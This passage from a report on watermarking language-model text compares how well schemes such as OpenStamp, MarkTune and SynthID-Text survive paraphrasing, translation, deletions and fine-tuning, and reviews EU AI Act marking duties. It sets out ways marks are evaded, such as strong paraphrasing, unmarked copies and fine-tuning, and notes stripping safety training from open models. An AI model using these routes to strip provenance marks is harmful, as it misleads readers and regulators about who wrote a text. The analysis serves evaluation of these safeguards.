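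The length of the text affects detection far more than these settings do. MarkTune's detector detected 41.4% of texts with 50 tokens, 73.6% with 100 and 99.2% with 400. Someone who uses a marked model only for short messages will often avoid detection without trying.

### Paraphrasing and translation

A user can also have another model rewrite the marked text. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to paraphrase 200-token texts from two marked models. They included SIR, a decoding-based scheme that chooses its green tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text. The table gives detection rates after paraphrasing, at a false positive rate of 1%.

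| Watermark | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 90.7% | 79.1% |
| OpenStamp without alignment by meaning | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| SIR | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Noise on output biases | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| Distilled green list | 60.2% | 59.6% |
| GaussMark | 55.0% | 40.9% |

GaussMark comes last partly because its watermark was harder to detect even before paraphrasing. On Llama 2, paraphrasing lowered GaussMark's detection rate by about 30 percentage points, from 84.6%, and the distilled green list's by about 38 points, from 98.6%. OpenStamp's rate fell by only 9 points. On Mistral, OpenStamp's lead over SIR is too small to be conclusive.

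OpenStamp's advantage comes largely from how it chooses its green lists. Suppose a paraphrase changes "The storm destroyed the old bridge" to "The storm wrecked the old bridge". If a hash rule chooses each list using one preceding token, replacing "destroyed" with "wrecked" gives the second "the" an unrelated list. If the rule uses four preceding tokens, the lists for "old", "bridge" and the following word change as well. These words are still in the text, but they are now green only by chance.

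OpenStamp's lists depend on the meaning of the context, so replacing "destroyed" with "wrecked" barely changes them, and the unchanged words still count as evidence of the watermark. The new word carries no deliberate signal because the paraphrasing model has no access to the lists. Noise on the output biases has a similar advantage over hashing because it favours the same tokens in every context.

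The second row of the table tests this explanation. Without the matrix that aligns hidden states by meaning, OpenStamp's detection rate fell by 14.5 points on Llama 2 and 5.9 points on Mistral. Changing the embedding model used to train the matrix made little difference. With two alternative models, OpenStamp still detected 87.7% and 86.1% of paraphrased texts from Llama 2.

*MarkTune* compares a wider range of edits on texts from Qwen3-4B-Base. It used Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing, at a mild and a strong setting, and also translated texts into French and back. These are the detection rates in percent at a false positive rate of 1%:

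| Watermark | Unedited | 20% of words deleted | Mild paraphrase | Strong paraphrase | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarkTune | 96.4 | 48.4 | 85.2 | 25.4 | 85.8 |
| GaussMark | 78.8 | 36.6 | 43.8 | 13.8 | 57.4 |
| Distilled green list | 76.2 | 58.2 | 27.4 | 3.0 | 40.4 |
| Gumbel sampling | 98.0 | 94.8 | 74.8 | 14.6 | 84.6 |
| SynthID-Text | 98.6 | 89.0 | 57.6 | 7.4 | 81.8 |
| Green-list decoder, δ = 2 | 99.8 | 74.6 | 37.2 | 3.8 | 55.2 |

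MarkTune did better than the decoding-based watermarks after paraphrasing and worse after random deletions. Its detector measures how the original language model's predictions of the text would change with the weights. Random deletions make the text ungrammatical, which probably disturbs those predictions more than a fluent paraphrase does. People who want usable writing are more likely to paraphrase than to make random deletions.

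Dipper paraphrased some schemes' texts more heavily than others. At the strong setting, it changed about 79% of the tokens in MarkTune's texts and 88% in the distilled model's. But no watermark survived that setting well, and even MarkTune's detector missed three quarters of the texts.

### Unmarked models

Someone with a model capable of rewriting text could often have that model write the text instead. No watermark can prevent this, because a watermark affects only the model that carries it.

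Users may be able to avoid a watermark by using an unmarked copy of the same model. If a developer has already published the original weights, adding a watermark to a later upload leaves the earlier copies unmarked. Marking only a new generation of models has a similar weakness, because the previous generation remains available and may be good enough to write an essay or a product review.

Users can avoid a watermark by switching to another developer's model, usually with little loss of quality, because the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading services. The loss is greater for difficult work that only the newest models do well. So although a watermark is evidence that a particular model wrote a text, its absence is very weak evidence that a person did.

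### False attribution

A text watermark can also point to the wrong author. For a hosted service, the main danger is spoofing, in which an outsider without the key imitates the mark to make harmful text appear to come from the provider. Gloaguen and colleagues don't consider spoofing a fundamental problem for open-weight models, because nobody needs to imitate the mark when anyone can download the model, get around its safety training and have it write harmful text that carries the genuine watermark.

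The detector is correct in such a case, but the match shows only which model produced the wording, not who ran the model or whether the owner provided or approved the text. If someone asks a marked model to rephrase another person's essay, the detector might also flag the new version, even though the ideas and most of the content came from that person.

If each recipient's copy has a separate mark, the owner can trace text only to a copy, not to the person who used it. If a customer shares the file or has it stolen, text from everyone who uses that file will carry the customer's mark.

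A watermark can pass to another model that learns from the marked one. *MarkTune* reports a test in which an unmarked Llama 2 7B (the student) learned to match the next-token probabilities of a marked one (the teacher). The detector found the watermark in 91.6% of the student's texts, compared with 98.2% of the teacher's. Both models had the same architecture, which favours transfer, and nobody has tested a smaller student. Still, an owner who finds the watermark in a text cannot be sure that the marked model wrote it.

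### The EU rules on marking

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to those already on the market before August, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The later date comes from an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

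The European Commission confirms that the duty to mark output falls on providers of AI systems, not on providers of models as such. A model is the set of weights, while a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot. A company that downloads an open-weight model and offers a chatbot in the EU therefore has to mark the chatbot's output, even if the weights already carry a watermark.

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) led the writing of the code. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign have to prove that their own measures are adequate. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Images and video normally need signed metadata as well, but plain text can't carry metadata, so the watermark alone is enough.

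According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the code suggested that open-weight models carry structural marks encoded in the weights during training. The final code only encourages signatories who provide models to add a watermark "at the model level", to make it easy for others to use and to supply a detector before the model goes on the market. Because its definition of model watermarking covers marks that a system adds while it generates text, an open-weight developer could apparently follow this advice by publishing a watermarking decoder alongside unmarked weights, although users could leave the decoder out.

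The code also requires less of signatories who use free and open-source licences. Other signatories must prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but these signatories need only alert users to this practice in the documentation. The exception makes little difference to plain text.

The rules on detectors matter more if a key leaks. Signatories must offer detection for free, though those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use. They may also limit access to text-watermark detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and journalists, while the results remain less reliable. A signatory who replaces a detector must ensure that the new one still recognises older marks. After a leak, a provider would therefore have to keep recognising marks made with the old key, even though outsiders could now forge them. Labelling such matches as weaker evidence would make sense.

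A company that runs the model on its own servers can meet the basic demand. In the tests on 200-token texts above, SynthID-Text was detected in 98.6% of unedited passages. Robustness is harder to achieve. The code lists word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation among the changes that marks should survive, but it sets no minimum detection rate and requires only what is technically feasible. Strong paraphrasing reduced detection to 7.4% for SynthID-Text and 25.4% for MarkTune, so neither would meet a strict reading of the requirement.

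The evidence does not show that a developer can guarantee marked output when people run an open-weight model themselves. OpenStamp and MarkTune work well in an unmodified model, but in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning on web text ruined every scheme within 500 steps. The code's list of changes covers edits to the content but not to the weights, so a watermark could pass the developer's own tests and still be missing from a chatbot that another company builds after fine-tuning the model. That company would still be responsible for marking its output, and could do so by adding a watermark in its own decoder.
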